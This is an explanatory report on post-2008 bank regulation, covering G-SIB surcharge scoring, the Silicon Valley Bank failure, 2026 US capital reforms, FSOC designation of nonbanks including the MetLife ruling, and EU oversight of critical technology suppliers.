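|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures 2.6% | 260 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms 3.0%; debts to them 2.7%; securities outstanding 1.8% | 250 |
| Substitutability | Payments 5%; assets in safekeeping 14%; underwriting 5% | 800, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives 6%; hard-to-value assets 3.5%; securities held for trading or sale 4% | 450 |
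| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims 2.3%; foreign liabilities 2.0% | 215 |

The five scores add up to 1,675, so the bank's final score is 335. The surcharge depends on which bucket that score falls into.

| Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | None |
| 130 to 229 | 1.0% |
| 230 to 329 | 1.5% |
| 330 to 429 | 2.0% |
| 430 to 529 | 2.5% |
| 530 to 629 | 3.5% |

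With $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the invented bank needs an extra $20 billion of common equity. The committee intended the top bucket to be empty, and no bank appeared in it in the annual lists up to 2025. The jump in the charge from 2.5% to 3.5% is meant to discourage the largest banks from growing into that bucket. If one did, the committee would add another bucket above it with a higher charge.

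The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same balance sheet totals get the same score. Supervisors can override the result only in exceptional cases. To guard against national favouritism, the committee scrutinises a home supervisor's proposal more closely if it would lower its own bank's requirement than if it would raise it. Few rules in this field guard so directly against leniency towards important firms. The committee's 2018 review added an indicator for trading volume to the formula (Mondaq, 2018).

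US banks must also calculate a second score, called Method 2, and apply whichever surcharge is larger. The Federal Reserve adopted this approach in a 2015 rule that applied the test to holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets (Federal Register, 2015). Method 2 drops substitutability and adds dependence on short-term funding from investors and other financial firms, which can disappear within days. The funding part of the score is the average amount of such funding, weighted by how easily it could be withdrawn, divided by average risk-weighted assets and multiplied by 350. If the invented bank has $300 billion of this funding, it scores 105 on this part.

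For the other four categories, Method 2 multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients. Suppose these yield 520 points, for a total of 625. Surcharges under Method 2 start at 1.0% and rise by half a percentage point for every 100 points, so this bank's surcharge is 3.0%. Because that exceeds the 2.0% from Method 1, the bank has to hold $30 billion instead of $20 billion.

A bank that grows exactly as fast as its rivals keeps the same score under Method 1 but gets a higher one under Method 2. If every dollar amount at the invented bank grows by 5% while its dependence on short-term funding stays the same, its total reaches 651 and its surcharge 3.5%. The Risk.net article *Fed's stricter G-Sib scoring punishes BofA, Goldman* reported that Method 2 would push the requirements of Bank of America and Goldman Sachs even further above the Basel level in 2026.

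### Whether the rules changed behaviour

Banks responded to the formula partly by adjusting the data used to calculate their scores. For most indicators, scores have depended on year-end data. The invented bank's score of 335 points is just above the boundary of 330. If it cuts its share of derivatives from 6% to 5% in December, its complexity score falls by 33 points and its final score by about 7, to 328. Its Method 1 surcharge then drops from 2.0% to 1.5%, which reduces the capital it needs by $5 billion if that method sets its requirement. It can increase its derivatives again in January.

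Some of the largest banks cut back at year-end to lower the scores that determine their capital surcharges. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities in the last quarter compared with other quarters, and did so more when they had more to gain from a lower score. Berry, Khan and Rezende, in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (2020), traced much of the American effect to fourth-quarter cuts in derivatives. These studies show that the surcharge is costly enough for banks to try to avoid it, and that official scores understate how important some banks are during the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve has proposed averaging several indicators over the year to weaken the incentive.

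The broadest assessment came from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies. Its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021) compared systemically important banks with other banks before and after the reforms. The global systemically important banks had roughly doubled their capital ratios since 2011. They had lost some of their share of the lending market to smaller competitors, but total credit to the economy had not shrunk as a result. The board also found that governments in several countries had continued to support failing banks. The comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the reforms from those of the long recovery and low interest rates of the same decade.

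Another test is whether lenders still give large banks a discount because they expect a government rescue. In *Expectations of Government Support* (2014), the GAO ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013, comparing the bond costs of large and small bank holding companies with similar credit risk. Large banks paid less in all 42 models in 2008 and 2009, but more in over half of them from 2011 to 2013. Most of the models also predicted that the discount would return if credit risk rose to crisis levels. This fits with investors valuing a guarantee only when they think they might need it, so the lack of a discount in calm years is weaker evidence than it seems that they no longer expect rescues.

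Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (*The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, 2025) compared what investors charged the big US banks to borrow before and after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, at the same estimated distance from insolvency. Creditors charged considerably more for the same risk after Lehman. They infer a large fall in the perceived probability of a bailout. Nobody can observe that probability, so the size of the fall depends on their model, but the direction agrees with the GAO's results for the later years.

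Depositors may have a different view from bondholders. In March 2023, many moved money from regional banks to the very largest ones. Some presumably expected the government to back a bank like JPMorgan in any circumstances, and others may have preferred a bank with more capital and closer supervision. Both critics and defenders of the post-2008 rules can cite these transfers, because the transfers alone don't show which motive was behind them.

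### The rejected living wills

In its resolution plan, or living will, a bank must identify the services that others depend on, show how they would continue during an ordinary bankruptcy, and estimate how much cash each subsidiary would need. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plan. If both find it not credible, the bank must fix it. If it fails, the agencies can impose higher capital requirements or limit its growth, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of itself.

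On 13 April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave them until 1 October to correct them. Only the FDIC objected to Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve objected to Morgan Stanley's. Neither bank faced the formal consequences, because the law requires both agencies to agree.

Four of the five banks fixed their plans. In December 2016 the agencies found that Wells Fargo had not, and barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it submitted a better plan.

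The episode is good evidence that officials will sometimes criticise important banks in public. They rejected the bankruptcy plans of five of the eight largest banks at once and published the reasons, and no run followed. But the year was calm, and the defects concerned a hypothetical bankruptcy, not hidden losses. The harshest penalty the agencies used was a four-month limit on expansion at a single bank. The plans remain untested, because no American G-SIB has failed since the agencies began reviewing them.

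### The 2018 law and the 2019 categories

Dodd-Frank set the threshold for enhanced supervision at $50 billion in assets. Banks somewhat above that size complained that they were paying for rules written for banks like Citigroup. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, was among those who lobbied for a higher threshold. He argued in a 2015 statement to the Senate that his bank's business did not present systemic risk.

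In May 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act with bipartisan support. It raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply enhanced standards to banks with $100 billion or more in certain circumstances. The case for the change was reasonable, since a $60 billion regional lender is far smaller than JPMorgan and compliance costs weigh more heavily on it. But the argument relied on size as a guide to danger, and size does not reflect risks such as concentrated, uninsured deposits.

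In 2019 the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies sorted banks into four categories, a policy known as tailoring. The table lists the main differences between the categories for American banking groups.

| Category | Which banks | Federal Reserve stress test | 30-day liquidity rule | Resolution plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | US G-SIBs | Every year | Full | Every two years |
| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion of cross-border activity | Every year | Full | Every three years |
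| III | $250 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion of certain riskier activities | Every year | Full, or reduced to 85% | Every three years |
| IV | Others with $100 billion or more | Every two years | Reduced to 70%, or none | None |

The rollback mainly eased rules for banks in the lower categories and for those with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which dropped out of the scheme altogether. The G-SIBs still faced the surcharge, the long-term debt rule and the closest examination. From 2018 to 2023, American law kept its heavier treatment of the most important banks but counted fewer banks as important.

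### Silicon Valley Bank under the lighter rules

Silicon Valley Bank already exceeded the original threshold in 2019, but it did not reach the new one until 2021, when its average assets passed $100 billion and it entered Category IV. The rules were then phased in slowly, and its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024, a year after it failed.

The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, found that under the earlier framework Silicon Valley Bank would have faced the full liquidity requirement, stricter capital rules, earlier stress tests and a resolution plan requirement. Reviewers estimated that its liquid assets would have been about 9% short of the full liquidity requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. A shortfall of that size would have forced the bank to discuss the problem with regulators months before the run. That alone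 would not have saved the bank, given how fast depositors left.

Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks. Examiners issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021 but still rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory. They knew that the bank had repeatedly breached its own limits on interest-rate risk. By November 2022 they planned to issue a formal finding on this, but they had not done so when the bank closed the following March. In 2022 the bank responded to a warning from its risk model by changing the model's assumptions. Examiners had also begun drafting an informal enforcement agreement, but more than seven months later they had not delivered it.

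Barr's reviewers linked part of the delay to the shift in supervisory stance under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Staff told them they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The number of supervisors also fell by about 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banking assets grew by 37%.

Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, disagreed. In London on 18 September 2026, she announced the initial findings of an independent review that she said she had been calling for since June 2023 (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). The review, by the consulting firm Starling, concluded that supervisory staff knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022 and did not act promptly. It blamed unclear authority over decisions and a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which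 staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were sure of being right. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Bowman said that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delays, and that Quarles had left the post in October 2021.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had already questioned Starling's hiring because of the firm's ties to Quarles. She said the findings appeared to "rewrite history". The Federal Reserve did not publish the full report with the speech, and the preliminary version mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*).

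Both reviews describe staff who waited for certainty, but they differ on whether Quarles's policy caused this habit or the habit already existed. Evidence that examiners were just as slow before 2018 would support Starling, but nobody has yet published a systematic comparison. Quarles's departure in 2021 proves little, because the expectations a senior official sets can outlast him. Bowman's finding concerns supervisors' delay, so it does not refute the separate point that the 2019 rules exempted the bank from a liquidity requirement it would have failed.

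### Where the American rules stand in late 2026

In July 2023, after that year's bank failures, regulators proposed a rule that would have raised capital requirements for the bank holding companies it covered by an estimated 16%, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve floated a milder version that would have raised them by 9% for the G-SIBs, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks strongly opposed the plan, and the agencies paused it. The new proposals differ significantly from that plan, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*.

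In February, Bowman (2026) told senators that the Federal Reserve was reconsidering all four parts of its capital rules for large banks. By 1 December it had finished two of them.

| Rule | Position on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Final; loosened for the G-SIBs |
| Stress tests | Final since 30 September 2026 |
| Basel III risk-based capital rules | Proposed in March 2026; final version pending |
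| G-SIB surcharge | Proposed in March 2026; final version pending |

The leverage ratio compares capital with total exposures, without weighting them for risk. G-SIB parent companies used to need 5% and their main bank subsidiaries 6%. The revised rule, published in December 2025, requires 3% plus half of the bank's Method 1 surcharge, with the total capped at 4% for the subsidiaries. The invented bank's parent would go from 5% to 4%. The Federal Reserve describes the change as returning the ratio to its role as a backstop. The argument for that is good, since a strict ratio makes banks hold as much capital against Treasury bonds as against risky loans. But a backstop matters most when the risk weights are wrong, and Silicon Valley Bank's bonds had low risk weights.

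The Federal Reserve voted six to one to approve the stress test changes. It will average results over two years and ask for public comment each year on its scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed said it aimed to make the tests more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. Averaging makes requirements easier to plan for, but publishing the models in advance also lets banks learn which assets have smaller projected losses in the test and buy more of them, much as they already trim derivatives in December.

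The Federal Reserve estimates that the pending proposals would cut common equity requirements by a further 4.8% for banks in Categories I and II, 5.2% for those in Categories III and IV, and 7.8% for smaller banks, as reported in American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. These are percentages of the requirement itself, so a Category I or II bank that had to hold $110 billion would have to hold about $5.3 billion less.

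The proposed surcharge keeps both methods. It would lower the Method 2 coefficients once to account for past growth, adjust them each year for inflation and economic growth, and smooth the jumps between score bands. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks, wants a full adjustment for the 91% growth in the economy's dollar value since 2012. Its paper *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* puts the average American surcharge in 2026 at 2.7%. At the invented bank, the full adjustment would cut the points that come from fixed coefficients from 520 to 272. The bank's total score would fall to 377, and its surcharge would fall from 3.0% to 2.0%, the same as under the international method.

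The Forum's point about growth is fair, because a bank that only keeps pace with the economy has not become more dangerous to it, but this leaves open whether the starting level was high enough. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, opposes the one-time cut and argues that G-SIB capital requirements should rise. It has also sued, accusing Bowman of secret meetings with the heads of large banks to shape the rules. In November the Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature, since the rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). On 1 December Bowman told a House committee that she expected to finalise both proposals shortly, without giving a date.

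Supervision has changed as much as the capital rules. An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal demand that the bank fix it and prove that it has. The OCC and the FDIC finalised new standards for these demands and for what counts as an unsafe practice (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). Regulators now issue fewer formal demands and more supervisory observations, which banks may handle through their own procedures. Officials at an industry conference in November warned banks that ignoring an observation could lead to a formal demand, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026).

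Bowman supports this because she thinks examiners should concentrate on weaknesses that could cause serious financial harm. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports her view, since the bank had 31 open findings but the planned one on interest-rate risk was not among them. But the bank also left formal demands unresolved for months, and it seems unlikely that it would have acted faster on an informal observation.

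Other changes could speed up decisions. Examiners now send unresolved concerns to senior supervisors every month. In October Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would organise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, in place of the twelve districts. She also plans to propose raising fixed-dollar thresholds every five years for inflation and growth, and revising the 2019 large-bank categories, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). She has not yet given new figures for those categories.

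Congress may resist the rollback. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Warren is expected to lead the Senate Banking Committee. Jones Walker's *Oversight Is Coming* (2026) predicts mainly hearings and document requests, because the president would probably not sign new laws.

### Switzerland's demands on UBS

Switzerland has taken the opposite course since 2023. In March of that year, Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank and a G-SIB, lost its depositors' confidence while still meeting its capital requirements. The Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution that would have imposed losses on bondholders and kept the bank running. Despite more than a decade of planning for the failure of a G-SIB, they doubted the plan and instead arranged a sale to UBS, a larger rival, with emergency loans and a state guarantee against some losses. UBS later gave up the guarantee without using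 it. The authorities also wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, though shareholders received about 3 billion francs.

The rescue left Switzerland with one global bank, whose balance sheet is much larger than the country's annual output. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital at the parent bank, where existing rules required only partial backing. It argued that a parent that has to sell a foreign unit in a crisis may get much less than the value in its accounts, and that Switzerland has no second large bank to take over UBS. The government estimated that UBS would need up to $26 billion more common equity. UBS called the demand extreme and warned that it would hurt its ability to compete abroad.

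## The US power to designate firms that are not banks

The Federal Reserve's surcharge and stress tests apply to bank holding companies, but some of the most dangerous firms in 2008 were not bank holding companies. State commissioners supervised AIG's insurance companies, but no regulator had much control over the AIG unit that had promised banks around the world to cover their losses on mortgage securities. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank that the Federal Reserve did not supervise.

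Congress responded in section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators, place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and its other nine voting members are the heads of eight federal financial agencies and an insurance expert appointed by the President. The Federal Reserve examines a designated company and sets standards for it on matters such as capital, liquidity and risk management.

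### How the Council designates a company

The Council may designate a company on either of two grounds, which it restated in its March 2026 proposal for new guidance (Federal Register, 2026). The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could threaten that stability. The second ground can therefore apply to a profitable company, provided that the harm reaches the financial system.

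Congress listed ten factors for the Council to consider, including the company's leverage (its debt relative to its capital), its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender, its reliance on short-term borrowing, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The Council may add other risk-related factors. Congress did not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold score, so the Council has far more discretion than a supervisor who applies the Basel formula to a bank.

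The Council reviews a company in two stages. In stage 1, it uses public information and regulators' files. It must notify the company at least 60 days before voting on whether to move to stage 2, and the company may submit material. In stage 2, the Council asks for internal information, such as the company's funding terms and its exposure to particular trading partners. It does not name the company publicly during the review, which reduces the risk that news of it will unsettle creditors.

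The Council then votes on a proposed designation. Two thirds of the voting members in office must agree, and the Treasury Secretary must be one of them. With ten members in office, that means seven votes. Because the Secretary has a veto, the Council is very unlikely to designate a company against the administration's wishes.

The company receives a written explanation and can demand a private hearing, after which the Council votes again under the same rule. The company can challenge a final designation in a federal district court. The judge asks whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the Council ignored something it had to consider or failed to give adequate reasons. The Council must also review every designation at least once a year and lift it if the company no longer meets the legal standard.

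### Four companies and three ways out

The Council has designated four companies, all in 2013 and 2014, and none is still designated, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes in its analysis of the new proposal.

| Company | Designated | Released | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Sold most of its business |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after earlier shrinkage |
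| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote, without shrinking |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Won in court; government dropped its appeal in 2018 |

GE Capital was the lending arm of General Electric, a maker of jet engines and power turbines. It had relied heavily on short-term borrowing and was among the largest users of the FDIC's debt guarantee during the crisis. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the Council released GE Capital from designation in June 2016, the company had cut its assets by more than half, reduced its short-term borrowing and given up its US banks.

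This is the exit supporters of designation would hope for, since GE Capital became less dangerous and then stopped facing extra rules. Some of the risk moved elsewhere, however. Wells Fargo, one of the eight American G-SIBs, bought a large part of GE Capital's commercial lending business. The sale put the loans in a bank that already had year-round examiners, but it also made a systemically important bank larger.

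AIG had shrunk too, but it changed less under designation than GE Capital had. By 2017 it was about half its pre-crisis size, and most of that reduction came before the Council designated it in 2013. The Council released AIG in September 2017 over the objections of three members. The decision was not purely partisan, since Janet Yellen, the Federal Reserve chair at the time and an Obama appointee, supported it.

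Prudential, a life insurer, contested its designation at a hearing in 2013 but did not sue. When the Council released it in October 2018, it had more assets than when it was designated. The Council relied on a new analysis of the damage that Prudential's failure would do and on changes in insurance regulation. A regulator may properly revise a mistaken estimate, but the case shows that a company can be released without shrinking if the regulator's assessment changes.

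Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan and a former Federal Reserve lawyer, opposed Prudential's release from designation. In March 2019 he urged the Senate Banking Committee to keep designation usable. He thinks rules for particular activities can't replace it, because a company's combination of activities can be dangerous even when each one looks manageable.

### What the judge found missing in the MetLife case

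MetLife, the largest US life insurer, sued in January 2015. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded its designation on 30 March 2016 in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She first issued only a two-page order and kept her reasons sealed. In those reasons, which the court released a week later, she described the Council's process as "fatally flawed", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016).

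Collyer found three things missing, including an assessment of how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress. In its 2012 guidance, the Council had promised to assess this using factors such as leverage and short-term funding. Instead, it assumed that MetLife was already in distress and analysed only the consequences. The Council argued that it had always intended this approach. Collyer replied that an agency may change its interpretation if it explains why, but that the Council "insists that it changed nothing" (quoted in FindKnowDo's *D.C. District Court Calls FSOC's Review of MetLife's Status "Fatally Flawed"*).

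The Council had also not shown that MetLife's distress would do enough damage. The 2012 guidance defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to inflict significant damage on the broader economy. The Council added up other firms' exposures to MetLife but did not project their losses. Suppose 20 banks each have $2 billion at stake in an insurer, for a total exposure of $40 billion. If each bank has $100 billion of capital and recovers half its money, it loses 1% of its capital and is not in danger.

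That objection has force, but it can mislead because nobody can project a panic as precisely as a loan loss. When Continental Illinois and Citigroup were in trouble, officials mainly feared a wider panic. A judge who insists on estimated losses may make it hardest to designate the companies whose failure would mainly spread fear.

The third omission was the cost to MetLife. The Council had deliberately left it out because Congress did not include cost among the ten factors. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Michigan v. EPA*, which faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring cost when it decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate". Dodd-Frank similarly allows the Council to weigh other risk-related factors that it deems appropriate. Collyer reasoned that cost was one of them, since billions of dollars in new expenses could make a company more fragile.

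Officials who supported the designation objected that the heads of the US financial regulatory agencies had agreed with it and that the ruling contradicted lessons of the crisis. American Banker's *FSOC Shouldn't Be Shocked a Judge Slammed SIFI Process* rejects both arguments as irrelevant to the legal question. Jack Lew, the Treasury Secretary at the time, also complained that the judge was demanding a formal cost-benefit analysis. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, replied in The Washington Times (2016) that the Council had set the vulnerability requirement for itself. He is right about that, but his reply is weaker on cost, because the Council had never promised to consider it.

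The Council can avoid the finding on vulnerability in later cases by openly changing its guidance and explaining why. New guidance cannot remove the finding on cost, because Collyer based it on her reading of the statute. Her trial court opinion does not bind other judges, but no higher court has upheld or reversed it, because the government abandoned its appeal after the administration changed. A future Council must expect the next company to make the same arguments.

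The banking consultant Karen Shaw Petrou told Heltman at the time, in *‘Damning’ Ruling Against FSOC Could Cripple Council*, that the ruling's criticism of the process was harsh enough to undermine the whole framework's credibility. The Council has designated no company since. The ruling cannot be the only reason, because the Trump administration opposed new designations and the Biden administration made none. But it did make designation harder, since the Council now has to prepare to defend each one in court.

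### Guidance that changes with the administration

The Council has rewritten its guidance after each recent change of party in the White House. The 2012 version began with individual companies, first selecting nonbank financial companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. Critics of the designations repeatedly pointed out that undesignated competitors could sell the same products without the extra costs.

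In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the Council dropped the filter and adopted an "activities-based approach". It would first look for risky products or practices across many firms and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed. In 2023, under President Biden, the Council removed this order of priority. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose bringing back most of the 2019 approach.

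| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Activities, with companies as a last resort | Either, depending on the risk | Activities, with companies as a last resort |
| Must the benefits justify the costs? | Yes | No commitment | Yes, counting effects on economic growth |
| Does the Council assess how likely distress is? | Yes | No | Yes |
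| Harm that counts as a threat | "Severe damage" to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The 2026 proposal would also give companies a way to avoid designation, which Sullivan & Cromwell call an "off-ramp". At the end of stage 1, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the danger, and would generally expect them to deal with it within 180 days. If the company does what the Council asks, this could produce the same result as at GE Capital without years of supervision. The Council would have less bargaining power, though, if companies believed it would never designate them.

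Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Council's work, told its members that the bar for designation was "very high", as reported in American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Some of the officials who decide on designations would prefer not to have that power. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, said that the system was flawed from the start and that only Congress could fix it. Travis Hill of the FDIC said that designations inevitably pick winners and losers. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, had worked on MetLife's case as a private lawyer.

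The case for the activities-based approach is reasonable. If ten firms engage in the same risky practice, a rule for all ten is fairer than designating the largest one, and the practice can't move to the next firm. But the approach works only if some regulator has the power to act. The Council's formal recommendations to other agencies are not binding, and no regulator had adequate power over AIG's guarantees in 2008. The Council accepted this limit in its 2019 guidance, which gave activities outside existing regulators' authority as an example of when designation might still be right.

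The cost-benefit test is harder to defend in practice. If an insurer's failure would cost the economy $500 billion and designation lowers the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%, the expected benefit is $2.5 billion a year. If designation lowers the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, the benefit is $500 million. A designation that costs $1 billion a year is therefore justified only under the first estimate. The decision depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well. AIG, for example, still had a double-A credit rating until the day before its rescue.

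The costs of designation are also uncertain, because the Federal Reserve writes the detailed standards for a company only after the Council has designated it. For companies that behave much like banks, the Council proposes to estimate costs using the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. In the Federal Register notice, it concedes that the analysis could delay action against a real threat. It also promises not to require proof that distress is reasonably likely, which makes the test somewhat less strict.

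Under the proposal, the Council would also consider whether excessive regulation is holding back economic growth and so endangering financial stability. The concern has some basis, since a weak economy produces bad loans. But almost any rule slows growth to some extent, so this new factor would give a company under review another argument against designation.

The Council does not appear to have finalized the proposal. On 15 July 2026 it heard a presentation on the public comments and committed to keep working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the Council's September meeting covered household finances, banking rules and its own budget, and mentions no vote on the guidance. Unless the Council has acted since, the 2023 guidance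 still applies.

Finalising the 2026 proposal would slow the next reversal of the Council's guidance. In 2019 the Council committed to seeking public comment before changing its designation guidance. The Biden-era Council kept its methods for analysing risk in a separate document, which that commitment did not cover. The 2026 proposal would merge the two, so a later Council would have to seek comment before changing either. That delay may matter less than who sits on the Council. The Council designated no firms under the looser 2023 guidance, and a Treasury Secretary who opposes designation can block it under any guidance.

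### Does designation act as a tax or a badge?

Critics of designation have made two opposite complaints. Some say it acts as a tax, since the extra capital and supervision make a company less profitable and push it to shrink. Others say investors take it as a sign that the government will never let the company fail. Jeb Hensarling, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee from 2013 to 2019, was a prominent supporter of the second view. If he was right, designated companies should borrow more cheaply and should want to keep the label.

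The companies' behaviour mostly supports the tax view. MetLife went to court to lose its designation. In January 2016, while the case was still undecided, it also announced plans to separate much of its US retail business, and its chief executive cited the regulatory burden as a reason. In 2015 the investor Carl Icahn had urged AIG to split into three companies, partly to escape designation. A company that expected designation to lower its borrowing costs would have had less reason to avoid it.

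MetLife's share price also suggests that shareholders expected designation to cost them more than any implied guarantee was worth. The shares rose about 5% on the day of the ruling, which was the main news that day. General Electric's shares rose about 11% on the day in April 2015 when it announced the sale of GE Capital's assets, but this is weaker evidence because the company also promised to buy back up to $50 billion of its own shares, which would have raised the price by itself.

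Much of that cost reflected rules that investors expected, because the Federal Reserve never finished writing capital rules for the three designated insurers. The companies also had other reasons to shrink, such as low interest rates for the life insurers and poor returns on lending for GE Capital. Designation probably hastened their decisions, but four companies are too few to separate its effect from other causes.

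Shareholders' reactions are also poor evidence of a guarantee, because a rescue can protect creditors and still leave the owners with almost nothing, as at Continental Illinois. The badge theory is therefore mainly about bond prices. A fall in a designated company's borrowing costs would still not prove the theory, because creditors charge less to a company with more capital and closer supervision even if they expect no rescue. The Council's 2026 proposal lists both effects, counting a lower cost of capital as a possible benefit to the company and the loss of any "too big to fail" subsidy as a benefit to the economy.

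To tell the tax view from the badge view, a researcher would need to compare the bonds of a designated insurer with those of an undesignated insurer that had the same capital and risks, preferably during a crisis. GAO found that the discount for large banks faded once the 2008 crisis had passed. The Council's four designations all began after that crisis and ended before the next one, so nobody knows how creditors would have treated the label during one. The evidence favours the tax view for calm years and leaves the badge view untested for crises.

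The law gives a designated company no government guarantee. One of the Council's statutory purposes is to end the expectation that the government will shield large firms' shareholders and creditors from losses. Investors may still infer from a designation which failures officials fear most, though they already knew this about AIG before its designation.

### Why the Council could not designate an AI developer

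The Council can designate only nonbank financial companies. Under Dodd-Frank, a company counts as one if it is "predominantly engaged" in financial activities such as lending, insurance, securities dealing and investment advice. This means that at least 85% of its consolidated annual revenue or consolidated assets comes from or relates to those activities.

AI developers fall far short of that threshold. A company with $40 billion of revenue would need $34 billion from financial activities, and developers earn their money mainly by selling access to software. Selling that software to banks doesn't make the developer a lender. Its main assets, such as computing equipment and intellectual property, are not financial either. The test doesn't measure how many people depend on the company or how much damage its products could do.

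The Council designated GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, but not General Electric itself. By the same logic, it might be able to designate a subsidiary that an AI developer set up to finance data centres, if nearly all of the subsidiary's business was lending and the Council could show a threat to the financial system. The Federal Reserve would then supervise the subsidiary's lending, but would gain no authority over how the parent trained or released its models.

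The Council can study AI without designating any firm. Its purposes include identifying risks that arise outside financial markets, and at its July 2026 meeting it heard from its AI working group. It can ask bank regulators to deal with their banks' exposure to AI companies, or recommend legislation to Congress. Supervising a developer directly would require a new law, and some members of Congress have proposed separate designation powers for AI.

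## Financial regulators' oversight of critical technology suppliers

The Council cannot designate an AI developer, but European officials can designate a technology company as a critical supplier if many banks depend on it for essential work. They can then oversee the services it sells to financial firms, whatever else it does. The EU made its first such designations in November 2025 and the UK in July 2026.

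The argument for overseeing critical technology suppliers is that many financial firms depend on the same ones. A fault at a cloud provider, which rents out computing over the internet, can stop many banks at once, while a fault in a bank's own computers stops only that bank. In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage disrupted several European financial firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November lasted a day, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

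EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with a failure at an outside supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two thirds of all the reported incidents caused little or no disruption. The figures show that suppliers fail often, but not that these failures have yet endangered the financial system.

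### How the EU oversees suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Most of it binds financial firms, which must manage their technology risks, report serious incidents and test their systems. A separate part puts the most important technology suppliers under the oversight of three EU authorities, one each for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets.

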